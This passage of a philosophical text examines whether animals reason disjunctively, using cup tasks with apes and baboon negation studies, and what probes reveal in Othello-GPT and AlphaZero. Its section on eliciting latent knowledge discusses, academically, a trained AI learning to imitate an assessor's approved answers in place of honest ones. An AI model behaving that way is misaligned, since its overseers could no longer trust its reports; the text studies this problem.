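(C3) It did not go down B.

(C4) So it went down C.

This is a disjunctive syllogism, which starts from a list of alternatives, rules out all but one and concludes that the last is true. Andrew Aberdein describes a debate before King James at Cambridge in 1615, in which John Preston argued that dogs use logic. According to Preston, a hound has the first premise in his mind and "smells out the minor with his nose". Chrysippus himself, however, eventually decided that the dog used a simpler strategy, according to *Do chimpanzees reason logically?* (Engelmann, Haux and colleagues, 2023).

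If (C1) to (C4) describe what goes on in the dog, it has a proposition about three paths in mind before it knows which one the rabbit took, and it draws a conclusion. This is more than tracking where the rabbit went, and it looks a lot like making a judgment.

### One empty cup

Psychologists use cups to test whether animals reason by exclusion. *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring* (2026) traces the usual task to Grether and Maslow, and Josep Call modified it for a 2004 study of great apes. An experimenter shows the animal two empty, opaque cups, hides food under one of them behind a screen, and then lifts the other to show there is nothing under it. The animal may then choose one cup. According to Engelmann and colleagues, chimpanzees in Call's studies took the cup with the food in nearly every trial. Pepperberg, Gray and colleagues note in *Logical reasoning by a Grey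 parrot?* (2019) that some individuals of almost every species tested have succeeded, and so have 17-month-old infants.

An animal could succeed by avoiding any cup it has seen to be empty, since this leaves only one. But apes also choose correctly when they never see an empty cup. In one version, they learn that one cup holds an apple and the other a banana. They then see the experimenter with food taken from one of the cups, such as the apple, and go to the cup that still has food in it.

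Mody and Carey (2016), in *The Emergence of Reasoning by the Disjunctive Syllogism in Early Childhood*, considered a more serious alternative, which they called "maybe A, maybe B". The ape treats each cup as a place where there might be food, without connecting the two possibilities. When A turns out to be empty, the ape goes to B because B might contain food, just as before. On this account, it would be wrong to say even that the ape believes the food is in B, since it can search there without believing this, as someone can buy the last raffle ticket on the table without believing that it will win.

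Benjamin Jones and Call tested this in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (2024). They let chimpanzees choose one of two cups, then showed them what was in the other cup and took that cup and its contents away. The chimpanzee could keep its unopened cup or swap it for a piece of food half the size of the hidden piece. Chimpanzees swapped more often after seeing food in the discarded cup than after seeing that it was empty. If they had treated the cups as unconnected, the contents of one should have made no difference to how much they wanted the other. This choice is also better evidence of a belief about the unopened cup than a choice between that cup and an empty one, because a chimpanzee that keeps its cup gives up food it can see.

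### Two pairs of cups

Mody and Carey used four cups. The experimenter hides one sticker in A or B and another in C or D, and then shows the child that A is empty. B now certainly contains a sticker, while C and D each have an even chance. Different ways of choosing lead to different results:

| How the subject chooses | How often it takes B |
|---|---|
| At random from the cups it has not seen to be empty | 33% |
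| By guessing one cup in each pair, then taking either guess | 50% |
| In proportion to each cup's chance of containing a sticker | 50% |
| By always taking the likeliest cup | 100% |
| By disjunctive syllogism | 100% |

Avoiding the empty cup and "maybe A, maybe B" both belong in the first row. The second row comes from Brian Leahy and Carey's proposal that young children and animals imagine only one possibility and take it for a fact. Children aged three to five chose B more often than they would have using any of the simpler strategies. Children aged two and a half did not, although they could do the task with two cups.

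A child might still choose B only because the experimenter has just drawn attention to that pair. Gautam, Suddendorf and Redshaw therefore sometimes took a sticker out of A instead of showing that A was empty. B must then be empty, so the child should choose C or D. Children of two and a half did well when A was empty, contrary to Mody and Carey's result, but only five-year-olds reliably chose C or D when A had contained a sticker.

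Engelmann and colleagues gave the tasks to chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. All 16 did the two-cup task, and those that passed went on to the others. In the task with two pairs of cups, chimpanzees that saw an empty cup took the other cup of that pair only 48 per cent of the time. After seeing a cup with food, they switched to the other pair 85 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for random choice. In a task with three cups, where one cup certainly contained food and each of the others had an even chance, they chose the certain one 51 per cent of the time. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that accounts without deduction best fit their results.

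The proposal that an animal makes a single guess also predicts that it will choose the certain cup about half the time in these tasks. But chimpanzees mentioned in the study of swapping cups acted to keep access to two containers when they had not seen which one held the food, which is hard to explain if they had settled on one. The figures fit at least as well if animals choose each cup in proportion to its chance of holding food. When A is empty, the chances for B, C and D are 1, ½ and ½, so B should get half the choices. After food has come out of A, B should get none.

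A few animals have done better. Griffin, the grey parrot that Pepperberg and colleagues studied, passed both the three-cup and four-cup tasks. Ferrigno and colleagues let olive baboons open one of four cups and then choose again from the remaining three. Four baboons passed the preliminary tests. After opening an empty cup, three of these four chose the other cup in the same pair more often than chance, but after finding food they chose at random.

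Jones and Call (2025), in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*, tried both procedures with 19 apes of four species. When the experimenter removed the first cup, the apes switched pairs 60 per cent of the time if it was empty and 69 per cent if it contained food, so its contents made only a small difference. One orangutan did far better when she opened the first cup herself, switching in 8 per cent of trials after finding nothing and 89 per cent after finding food.

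She might have learned, without reasoning, to switch after finding food and otherwise stay. So Jones and Call retested the nine most successful apes and added trials in which both pieces of food were in one pair, where this rule gives the wrong answer. With these trials mixed in, the apes no longer responded to the contents of the first cup in the ordinary trials. The orangutan also made some of the mistakes that the rule would produce. Jones and Call think the task with four cups may be beyond great apes, but they also suspect it demands too much memory and attention to be a good test of reasoning. Since chimpanzees pass the swapping task, the second explanation seems at least as likely.

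### A map with numbers on it

Even a perfect score with four cups would not show that an animal had used a disjunctive syllogism, because always taking the likeliest cup gives the same result. Drawing on robotics, Michael Rescorla (2009) similarly argues in *Chrysippus' dog as a case study in non-linguistic cognition* that probabilistic reasoning over a cognitive map explains the dog's behaviour as well as a disjunctive syllogism does.

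Suppose the dog has a map of the fork on which each path has a weight, showing how likely the rabbit is to have gone that way. Each weight starts at one third. If the dog's nose is perfect, the weights are 0, ½ and ½ after the first sniff and 0, 0 and 1 after the second, so the dog has no reason to sniff a third time.

A real dog sometimes misses a scent. If it misses one in ten, then after finding nothing on a path it should multiply that path's weight by 0.1, leave the others alone, and divide all three by their new total so that they add up to 1 again:

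| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sniffing | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After finding nothing on A | 5% | 48% | 48% |
| After finding nothing on B | 8% | 8% | 83% |

The weight of C rises from 33 to 83 per cent, although the dog has not been near it. Running straight down C is worth the risk if it saves enough time. The dog only has to adjust three numbers to do this, and never needs a thought containing "or" or "not".

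The map need not contain a disjunction, even though its weights have to add up to 1, which only makes sense if the rabbit took exactly one of the three paths. A map can meet this condition without containing any statement of it, much as a chess program can bring its queen out early without containing the thought that it should. Weights do let a map show that something is in one of several places, which an ordinary map can't, but they don't give the dog a way to join any two thoughts with "or".

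### Opposites instead of "not"

José Luis Bermúdez offers an explanation somewhere between the syllogism and the map. *Evidence for compositionality in baboons (Papio papio)* (Dautriche, Buccola and colleagues, 2022) describes his notion of proto-negation, which lets an animal move from one concept to its opposite, but only within pairs it already has, such as present and absent. Full negation can apply to any thought, and Bermúdez argues that it requires something like a human language.

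With proto-negation, the dog could think of the rabbit as absent from A and from B. If it also expects a rabbit that is absent from both to be present on C, it can choose C without using a disjunction or a general idea of "not". This works because the rabbit must be either present or absent in each place. The same reasoning would be risky with opposites such as hot and cold, since a bath that isn't hot may be lukewarm.

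The cup tasks can't show which kind of negation an animal uses, because "empty" and "baited" are also a pair of opposites. So are "intact" and "broken", the two states of a hidden breadstick in the 2026 study of orangutans and chimpanzees. Dautriche and colleagues tested baboons for a more general kind of negation. They showed the baboons a cue on a touch screen, such as a yellow circle, followed by two coloured shapes, and rewarded them for touching the right one. Sometimes the right shapes were the yellow ones, sometimes the ones that weren't yellow, and sometimes those of a certain shape regardless of colour. The baboons needed an average of 17 blocks of 16 trials to learn the first rule, 53 for the second and 87 for the third.

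"Not yellow" was thus easier to learn than an arbitrary rule, even though the baboons began with a tendency to touch whatever resembled the cue. But each set had only two colours, so a baboon could have learned that yellow goes with purple. A second experiment used three objects. A plain cue meant the object that looked like it, and the same cue with four white crosses around it meant either of the other two. The six baboons that finished the training took an average of 72 blocks to learn a new cue that followed this rule, but 226 when a new cue reversed it, and three reached the limit of 4,000 trials without learning the reversed cue.

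This suggests the baboons had learned something about the crosses themselves. The crosses can't have stood for one fixed opposite, because two objects were correct each time. But 72 blocks is more than 1,100 trials, and anyone who understood the crosses as "not" should have needed very few. Dautriche and colleagues also allow that the crosses might have meant "different from", which would still be a kind of proto-negation.

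Two members of the same team helped run a follow-up, with mixed results. Reboul, Claidière and colleagues (2025) trained baboons on rules of this kind and tested whether they would apply them to new colours and shapes (*Testing semantic compositionality in baboons (Papio papio) through relearning and generalization*). In three experiments, the baboons did not. In a fourth, the researchers again measured how long baboons took to learn a rule with new items. Five baboons that kept the same rule learned it quickly, while none of the seven whose rule had been reversed learned it within 90 blocks.

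The original effect was replicated, but this does not show that the baboons could apply "not" to something new. They may have memorised each combination of cue and object and merely become used to the cue. The failures are also hard to interpret. In the third experiment, the baboons performed at chance with new colours even when there was no negation cue and they only had to pick the matching colour, so the problem was not just with negation. Baboons have managed this kind of matching in other studies.

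### What we can say about the third path

The syllogism, the pairs of opposites and the weighted map all predict that the dog will run down C. On each account, the dog is also in a state that is accurate only if the rabbit went down C, or at least one that puts most of its weight on C. We therefore don't have to choose between the accounts to say that the dog believes the rabbit went down C. Its behaviour supports this better than an ape's choice between two cups supports a belief about the second cup. The dog stops sniffing and runs, as it would if it had picked up the scent, which suggests more than a preference for C over the paths where it found nothing.

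The dog's behaviour does not, however, favour attributing the belief in (C1). Only the syllogism requires the dog to use a disjunction as a premise, and the other two explanations predict everything the dog does. As with the two interpreters of Ella, a correct prediction that both sides make is no reason to prefer either.

We might be able to defend a weaker report, made while the dog is sniffing A, that it thinks the rabbit went down one of these paths. If the dog's map puts the rabbit on A, B or C and nowhere else, the truth-guarantee allows this report, just as it allowed us to say that another dog thinks its master is in the house. We could check whether the dog tracks this vaguer content by letting it glimpse the rabbit under a hedge beside the fork. If it stops searching the paths, its search depended on the rabbit's having taken one of them. But the disjunction in this report is our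 summary of the dog's map. It explains why the dog is searching these paths and not the hedge, without implying that the dog derives anything from a disjunction.

### Telling the explanations apart

If the dog uses a weighted map, its past experience should affect how thoroughly it checks. Suppose rabbits at this fork have taken path A eight times out of ten, and B and C once each. Assume again that the dog misses one scent in ten. After it finds nothing on A or B, the weights are 42 per cent for A, 5 for B and 53 for C, so it should sniff C before running, or go back to A. A dog that had accepted (C2) and (C3) would run down C regardless of what earlier rabbits did. Checking that varied with experience would not rule out every kind of syllogism, though, because a careful reasoner could doubt her premises to different degrees.

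To test whether an animal grasps full negation or only pairs of opposites, we could teach it a sign for "not" with a few familiar things, then combine the sign with something new that has no obvious opposite. The animal would pass if it responded correctly in the first few trials. The baboons have not yet passed such a test.

A third test would use alternatives that aren't all places. An animal might learn that either there is food in the red box or the keeper has not come today. If it sees that the box is empty and at once stops waiting at the feeding hatch, it has combined a fact about a box with a fact about a person's movements, which it couldn't do with only a map of boxes. If the animal could make similar inferences about tools, other animals and times of day, it would be much more plausible that it has something like our "or".

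A defender of the probabilistic account could still add "the keeper has not come" to the animal's list of possibilities and give it a weight. Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, describes the same problem with experiments on whether chimpanzees know what others see. Robert Lurz proposed one in which a red screen makes a yellow banana look orange, like the fakes that a dominant chimpanzee ignores. A subordinate might take the banana because it understands how the banana looks to the dominant chimpanzee. Buckner points out that the subordinate could make the same choice by grouping situations by what it can observe and how others behave in them. He thinks no experiment will end the dispute until researchers agree on what it takes for a state to represent something.

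If a creature can list any possibilities it can think of, rule out any of them and act on what remains, I think we have little reason to deny that it can think disjunctively, whether or not it uses numbers. Mody and Carey also distinguish whether a creature can make an inference from how its mind carries it out. Psychologists still argue about whether adult humans reason by applying rules to sentence-like premises or by building models of how things might be. We credit ourselves with the ability without having settled that question, so it would be unfair to require an answer for dogs before crediting them with it.

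### Inferring and judging

*The Lower Bounds of Belief* (2026) proposes that animals with beliefs should have at least some representations with a language-like structure, and counts logical inference as a sign of that structure. Its evidence includes the parrot and the baboons that learned the crosses. If this is right, success at exclusion matters for whether an animal has any beliefs at all. But the evidence is thin, and it would be strange if discovering that the dog used a weighted map made "the dog believes the rabbit went down C" false. A dog that picks up the rabbit's scent on C needs no inference, yet it is just as correct to say that it believes the rabbit went down C.

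Inference is more relevant to whether an animal makes judgments, but it isn't sufficient. A mechanism in the visual system might compute how far away something is by ruling out alternatives, without the animal judging anything. *The Nonlinguistic Mind* takes inference to involve being responsible for what one concludes, and argues that at least some animals without language can have reasons and present them to others. Running down the third path is not evidence that an animal can do this.

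Suppose, however, that the dog passed every test we have described and really reasoned from a disjunction. It would then entertain propositions and accept some of them, so it would make judgments, but they might not be the ones we report. Its premise might be closer to "that smell went this way, this way or this way" than to anything about a rabbit and three paths. "The dog believes that the rabbit went down C" would still need an anchor, namely the fact that the smell belongs to a rabbit.

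If the dog gets some way down C, finally sniffs, and finds nothing, its next move would not show whether it had reached a conclusion or was following a weighted map. A dog that treats its conclusion as an answer that could be wrong should go back and check A and B again. A dog with a weighted map should do the same, because if it misses one scent in ten on every path, a failed sniff on each brings the weights back to one third each.

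## Networks that play Othello and chess: internal representations that differ from ours

Nobody can read the premises in a dog's brain to confirm whether the dog at the fork reasons about smells rather than rabbits. Researchers can get much closer to reading the premises of a small neural network, because they can record every number it computes and change any of them. They have done this most thoroughly with a network trained on Othello. The network represents the board, but not in the terms researchers first looked for.

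In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the player then flips the trapped discs. A disc can therefore change colour many times. To work out which moves are legal, a player needs to know each disc's current colour, not just who placed it.

### A network that saw only lists of moves

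In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves. Each move was one of 60 symbols, one for each square where a player can put a disc. The researchers didn't give the network the rules, a picture of the board, or information about which squares are neighbours. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games.

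The network's top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time after training on random games and 5.17 per cent after training on championship games, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memory can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5 from the training data, about a quarter of all possible games, the retrained network's top-ranked move was still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

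But the network might have picked legal moves using rules of thumb about lists of moves, without anything inside it that corresponds to a board. To find out, Li and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a particular feature from a network's internal activity. Othello-GPT computes 512 numbers for each move at each of its eight layers. They recorded these numbers for many positions, labelled each position with the true state of a given square (black, white or empty), and trained a probe to predict the label from the numbers. They then tested the probe on new positions.

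A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results for each label, and picks the label with the highest total. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than their 27 per cent error rate on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which can combine the numbers in more complicated ways, did far better. The best was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent on an untrained network.

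*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe leaves open whether the network or the probe computed the board. The list of moves determines the board, so a powerful enough classifier could work it out from any accurate record of the moves. The poor results on the untrained network count against the probe having done so, but editing provides better evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe reported a different state for one square, then let the network finish its computation. If the network uses this representation of the board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

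The network's new predictions mostly matched the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the researchers counted the illegal moves among the network's top predictions and the legal moves missing from them. The new predictions averaged 0.12 such errors per case, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions scored against the altered board. In another 1,000 cases, where the altered board could not have arisen in any legal game, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

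The network therefore seems to track the state of each square. Its internal state depends reliably on the moves, guides its predictions, and can be wrong, as it is after an edit. Later layers could undo an edit, so Li and colleagues had to repeat it layer by layer. The network still had access to the earlier moves and could use them to restore the right disc, whereas the desert ant made no such correction at its own nest entrance.

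### Mine and theirs

The poor results of the linear probes turned out to depend on the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. (I will write "theirs" for "yours".) With these labels, linear probes read the board almost perfectly:

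| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | 99.6% |

A linear probe cannot recover a disc's colour from a network that stores only whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let *m* be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The disc is black when *m* and *t* are equal, and white when they differ. Suppose a linear probe computes *am* + *bt* + *c* and classifies the disc as black if the total is positive and white if it is negative. To classify every black disc correctly, *a* + *b* + *c* and −*a* − *b* + *c* must both be positive. Their sum is 2*c*, so *c* must be positive. To classify every white disc correctly, *a* − *b* + *c* and −*a* + *b* + *c* must both be negative,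 so *c* must be negative. No choice of weights meets both conditions. A nonlinear probe can succeed because it can in effect multiply *m* by *t*.

The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed set of numbers that stood for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" on a given square, instead of adjusting the network's numbers little by little. After they changed a disc's owner this way, the network made an average of 0.10 errors per case, compared with 2.72 without the edit. After they erased a disc, it made an average of 0.02, compared with 2.73.

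Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers may project their own preconceptions onto a network when they choose what to look for. The label "mine" may be another preconception, since Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves and has no side of its own. "Belongs to whoever moves next" would be a more cautious description.

### From "mine" to "black"

Anyone who says "the network thinks the disc on F5 is black" is using a word that doesn't match the network's state. The report is still legitimate if the reporter has the right anchor. Suppose the network represents the disc on F5 as mine:

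(q) The disc on F5 belongs to the player whose turn it is.

(A) It is Black's turn.

(p) The disc on F5 is black.

If (q) and (A) are true, (p) must be true, so the report passes the truth-guarantee test we used for Ralph and the dog outside the study. It also passes the stricter test, because if (A) and (p) are true, (q) must be true. We can therefore use the report to say when the network is mistaken as well as to explain its predictions.

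The point of reference changes with every turn. If a disc stays black for ten moves while the players alternate, an accurate network has to keep switching between "mine" and "theirs" for that square. We keep reporting the same belief, that the square is black, although the network's internal state changes. People do something similar when they use "today" and then "yesterday" to keep track of the same date.

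The reporter can get the anchor wrong by miscounting turns. Black moves first, but a player with no legal move has to pass, so Black doesn't always make the odd-numbered moves. Nanda and colleagues labelled their positions as if Black did, and Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, notes that the lists of moves given to Othello-GPT don't mark passes. Suppose nobody has passed before Black plays the 41st move, which leaves White with no legal move. Black will then play the 42nd as well. The disc on F5 is black, and the network accurately represents it as mine. A reporter who relies on counting will think it is White's turn, say "The network thinks the disc on F5 is white," and blame the network for her own mistake.

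This assumes that (q) really is the truth condition of the network's state. Perhaps the network also relies on counting, and its state has a different truth condition:

(q*) The disc on F5 belongs to the player whose turn it would be if nobody had ever passed.

Nanda and colleagues found parts of the network that attend only to every other move, which looks like counting. But when Garg tested the same network on 1,000 random games, it predicted a legal move 98.67 per cent of the time after a pass, compared with 99.94 per cent overall. If it simply alternated between the players, it would choose moves for the wrong side after a pass. This favours (q), although checking what linear probes read from the network just after a pass would be a more direct test.

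The report needs other anchors too, such as the fact that a particular symbol stands for F5. It does so only because the people who wrote the lists used it for F5. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) counts this convention among the "bridge principles" that connect the network's states with the game. The network could not learn from the random games which corner of the board we call A1. Rotating the board 180 degrees turns every legal game into another legal game, so swapping the symbols for A1 and H8, and for every other such pair, would leave the range of possible games unchanged.

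In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained a network on ordinary Othello and on a version with scrambled symbols. The linear probes' weights for the two versions looked unrelated, with an average similarity of about 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match. After the researchers rotated one set of weights to fit the other as well as possible, the similarity rose to 0.98, whereas random weights reached only 0.68 after the same treatment. The network seems to have learned one way of representing a board and connected it with each set of symbols.

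Researchers have also trained networks on variants of Othello, including one in which a player flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. Many lists of moves are legal in both this variant and the standard game but lead to different boards, so any report about F5 also depends on which rules apply. A network trained on both games can't always determine which one is being played. Chawla and colleagues found a mechanism in the middle layers of such a network that represents which game is being played, and by altering it they could change which rules the network applied. Once the network represents which game it is, the reporter no longer has to supply that fact.

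### How much the network does with the board

Later studies have confirmed that the state of the board can be read from inside these networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they all learned the layout of the board, with up to 99 per cent accuracy. Garg tested how much of a probe's accuracy could be explained by much simpler information. He trained classifiers only on who placed each disc and when, without any of the flips, and they identified the state of a square about 80 per cent of the time. His linear probe for black and white scored only 74 per cent, so its partial success is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. His linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 99 per cent, which closes 92 per cent of the gap between the simple classifiers' accuracy and 100 per cent.

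*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) finds more structure in the network's state. An ordinary set of linear probes treats "F5 is mine" and "F5 is theirs" as two of 192 separate features. Lee and colleagues built a probe that represents the 64 squares and the three possible states separately and then combines them. It was just as accurate with little more than half as many parameters. They also used it to edit several squares at once, and the network then made almost no errors in predicting moves.

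This bears on whether the network has anything like concepts. Its representation of F5 combines with each of the three states, and its representation of "mine" combines with different squares. The generality constraint requires this sort of recombination, and the evidence for it here is more direct than the evidence from a bee's dance. But the network has only squares and states to combine, and it has no use for "mine" outside a game of Othello.

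Other evidence suggests that the network relies on its representation of the board less than the probes imply. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, the network often computed the right moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the usual account, that the network first updates the board and then uses it to find legal moves, but perhaps it uses shortcuts when few empty squares are left. It still used the representation late in the game, since edits to it worked, with 0.11 errors per case compared with 1.99 without an edit.

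Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how such networks learn something new. They invented arbitrary rules that depend only on the state of the board, trained the network further on a few examples of each rule, and checked how it extended the rule to other games. A network that generalises from the board position should treat two lists of moves alike whenever they lead to the same position, and should usually distinguish lists that lead to different positions. Across many such rules, the networks showed only a weak tendency to do this, and tended instead to generalise according to which moves were legal next.

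This doesn't undermine the report that the network thinks F5 is black if we only want to explain the moves it predicts, since the edits show that its state for F5 affects those predictions. But Cummins required a belief to be available as a premise for further reasoning, which would include reasoning about things other than the next move. By that standard, the network's states look less like beliefs than the probes' 99 per cent accuracy suggests.

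### Chess concepts without names

According to *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), researchers have obtained similar results in chess, where linear probes can find the pieces and edits shift the moves a network predicts. But people already have words for pieces and squares. A probe can only find features that somebody has thought to label, so it will miss any that nobody has a word for.

DeepMind's program AlphaZero is a good place to look for representations that differ from ours. Its designers built in the rules, but it learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player. In 2025 Lisa Schut and colleagues published a study that tried to extract from AlphaZero chess concepts that people lack, and to teach them to grandmasters.

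The researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the line of play it preferred from an inferior line it had considered. There are many such directions and most are useless, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. First, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified a candidate concept, and kept the concept only if this helped the weaker version find the right moves in new positions. Second, they compared AlphaZero's games with human games, and kept concepts that seemed to contain something absent from the human games.

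Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to some of them, and tried new puzzles. All four did better after studying the solutions. The researchers called the study preliminary, and it is too small to show much about how well such teaching works. If each player had been equally likely to do better or worse by chance, all four would have done better one time in 16. They might also have improved by getting used to the kind of moves AlphaZero plays, without learning the particular concepts.

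If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, we did better than with Fido, since we couldn't learn to recognise "fidobones" as he does. A grandmaster who has learned a concept from examples can sort new positions roughly as AlphaZero does, even if she can't define what they have in common. She could name the concept, and other players who had studied the same examples could use the name. We would then have extended our language to fit AlphaZero's state instead of translating the state into words we already had.

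Solving puzzles is still weak evidence that she has AlphaZero's concept. She may have recognised a combination of familiar ideas, such as giving up a pawn for space, that leads to the same moves in the positions the researchers chose. To tell which she used, we would need positions where the familiar ideas and AlphaZero's concept lead to different moves, much as we used a boiled bone and dried meat to choose between two reports about Fido.

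### When translation is guaranteed

John Wentworth and David Lorell have used what they call natural latents to work out conditions under which somebody else's concept must have a counterpart among ours. A latent is something that a predictor doesn't observe directly but uses to connect things it does observe.

Suppose someone has two coins. One lands heads nine times out of ten, and the other lands heads one time in ten. She secretly picks one, tosses it 100 times in the morning and 100 times in the afternoon, and publishes both lists of results. Which coin she picked meets two conditions:

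(L1) Once we know which coin it is, the morning's results tell us nothing more about the afternoon's.

(L2) Either list on its own is enough to tell us which coin it is.

(A list of 100 tosses leaves a tiny chance of error, but we can ignore it.) A latent that meets both conditions is natural. Suppose a network predicts the tosses as well as we do, using some internal variable N. We don't know what N means, but we know that it meets (L1), so anyone who knew the value of N could work out which coin it was.

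Suppose N did not determine the coin. By (L2), we could work out the coin from the morning's results, and so learn more about what to expect in the afternoon. But by (L1), once we know N, the morning's results give us no further information about the afternoon's. So N must determine the coin. In symbols, let X and Y be the two lists, and let C be the coin, where C = *f*(X) = *g*(Y). Given N, X and Y are independent, so *f*(X) and *g*(Y) are too. But these are the same variable, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. So C is constant given N, which means N determines C.

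N might contain other information. If N also meets (L2), the same argument works in reverse, so the coin determines N and we can translate in both directions. Wentworth and Lorell show that translation is still approximately possible when the conditions hold only approximately.

The Othello board meets these conditions only in part. Let X be the moves so far and Y the rest of the game, and suppose the players choose at random among legal moves. Once we know the board and whose turn it is, knowing the earlier moves doesn't help us predict the later ones, so (L1) holds. The earlier moves determine the board, but the later moves don't, because two boards that differ in one disc may allow the same continuation. So (L2) fails, and the argument doesn't show that a perfect predictor of moves would contain the whole board. Such a predictor would need only whatever affects the chances of later moves.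 Othello-GPT contains nearly the whole board anyway, though the probes become less accurate towards the end of the game.

The argument also assumes that both predictors agree about what they will observe. Fido and his owner don't, since he can smell things that she can't. AlphaZero and a grandmaster may disagree about how a game will go in the very positions where AlphaZero has something to teach her. So the argument doesn't guarantee that translation is possible in the cases where we would most like that guarantee. Translation may still be possible there, and the grandmasters' improvement is some evidence that teaching can help.

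### An honest answer and an approved answer

If a system could use language, we might hope to avoid the problem of translation by asking it what it believes. Training an AI system to answer such questions honestly, even when nobody can check its answers, is a problem researchers call "eliciting latent knowledge". In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that a large class of training methods cannot guarantee a solution.

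They simplify the problem by assuming that the system and its developers think about the world in terms of the same variables, and that every question clearly picks out one of them. This sets aside any mismatch between concepts, such as that between "mine" and "black". They also assume that the system isn't mistaken about what it observes. An answer counts as honest if it gives the value the system considers most probable, and as truthful if it gives the actual value. In suitable environments, a capable enough system with enough information will be honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding true answers seems sensible.

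But suppose we train an Othello network to say whether the disc on F5 is black, and our assessor works out whose turn it is by counting moves before he translates the network's "mine" and "theirs" into colours. We use only games in which nobody passes, so he marks every answer correctly. At least two policies would earn full marks. The network could give the colour of the disc, or it could give the answer that the assessor would approve. The two come apart only after a pass, and nothing in the training favours one over the other. (Friedl and colleagues use the example of a system that learns to judge computer code from an engineer who can't spot subtle errors.)

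Their main theorem generalises this. Suppose the assessor makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. A training method that does not favour any one of the systems that do equally well in training may produce one that imitates the assessor instead of an honest one. A further theorem covers assessors who make mistakes during training. If a system can learn to predict those mistakes, every system capable enough to earn the best possible marks in all circumstances will imitate the assessor.

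The main theorem shows that such a method may produce a dishonest system, not that it will or probably will, though the word "impossibility" in the title suggests a stronger result. The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that favour some systems over others for reasons besides their marks, such as what researchers find inside them. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback. With Othello-GPT, we could compare the answer about F5 with a linear probe's output and see whether an edit changes both. This is easier in Othello than in most subjects because we can always work out the true board.

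### Contents we might not be able to share

Friedl and colleagues admit that it is unclear what an honest answer would be to a question about something with no counterpart in the system's model of the world. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) take seriously the reverse possibility that AI systems might have contents people can't grasp. They argue in the rest of the book that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, but present their closing chapter on "alien content" as speculation.

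They warn against using human benchmarks to decide whether something has a mind. Aliens with perfect recall might notice that we can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago and wrongly conclude that we have no minds. We would make the same mistake if we concluded that a network has no contents because our labels don't fit its states. Othello-GPT was nearly such a case. When linear probes failed to find black and white, it would have been wrong to infer that the network had no simple representation of who owned each disc.

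But a label that doesn't fit is not evidence of alien content either, because the thing labelled may have no content. In an example from *Making AI Intelligible*, Lucie applies for a mortgage, and a network gives her a credit score of 550. She points to a number that one of its artificial neurons has produced, 13,483, and asks what it represents about her. The bank replies that it doesn't mean anything by itself. The 550 is about credit because the designers trained the network's final output to match scores given by human assessors, but they didn't train the neuron's output to match anything. With other data, the same network could have learned to rate people's political affiliation.

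The bank may be right, or the number may stand for something that we could describe only at great length, or for something that no human could think. To have a reason to prefer the last possibility, we would need to find out what the number depends on, how it affects the final score, and when it would be wrong. If we knew when it would be wrong, we would already know something about its content, as we do with Fido's belief. I don't see what would distinguish an alien content from no content at all if we could find no circumstances in which the number was wrong.

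## Language models and their internal states: when fluent words do not settle what is believed

If we ask Claude, Anthropic's language model, how many legs a spider has, it answers "eight". Because the answer is already in our own words, we hardly need any anchors to get from it to "it believes that spiders have eight legs". But we can't assume that the model is in any state that is accurate only if spiders have eight legs. With Fido we had the opposite problem. He was in a state that made him dig by the fence, but no sentence gave its content exactly.

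A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers, passes these lists through many layers of computation, and produces a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Engineers first adjust the model to predict a huge amount of existing text, then adjust it further to give answers that people rate highly.

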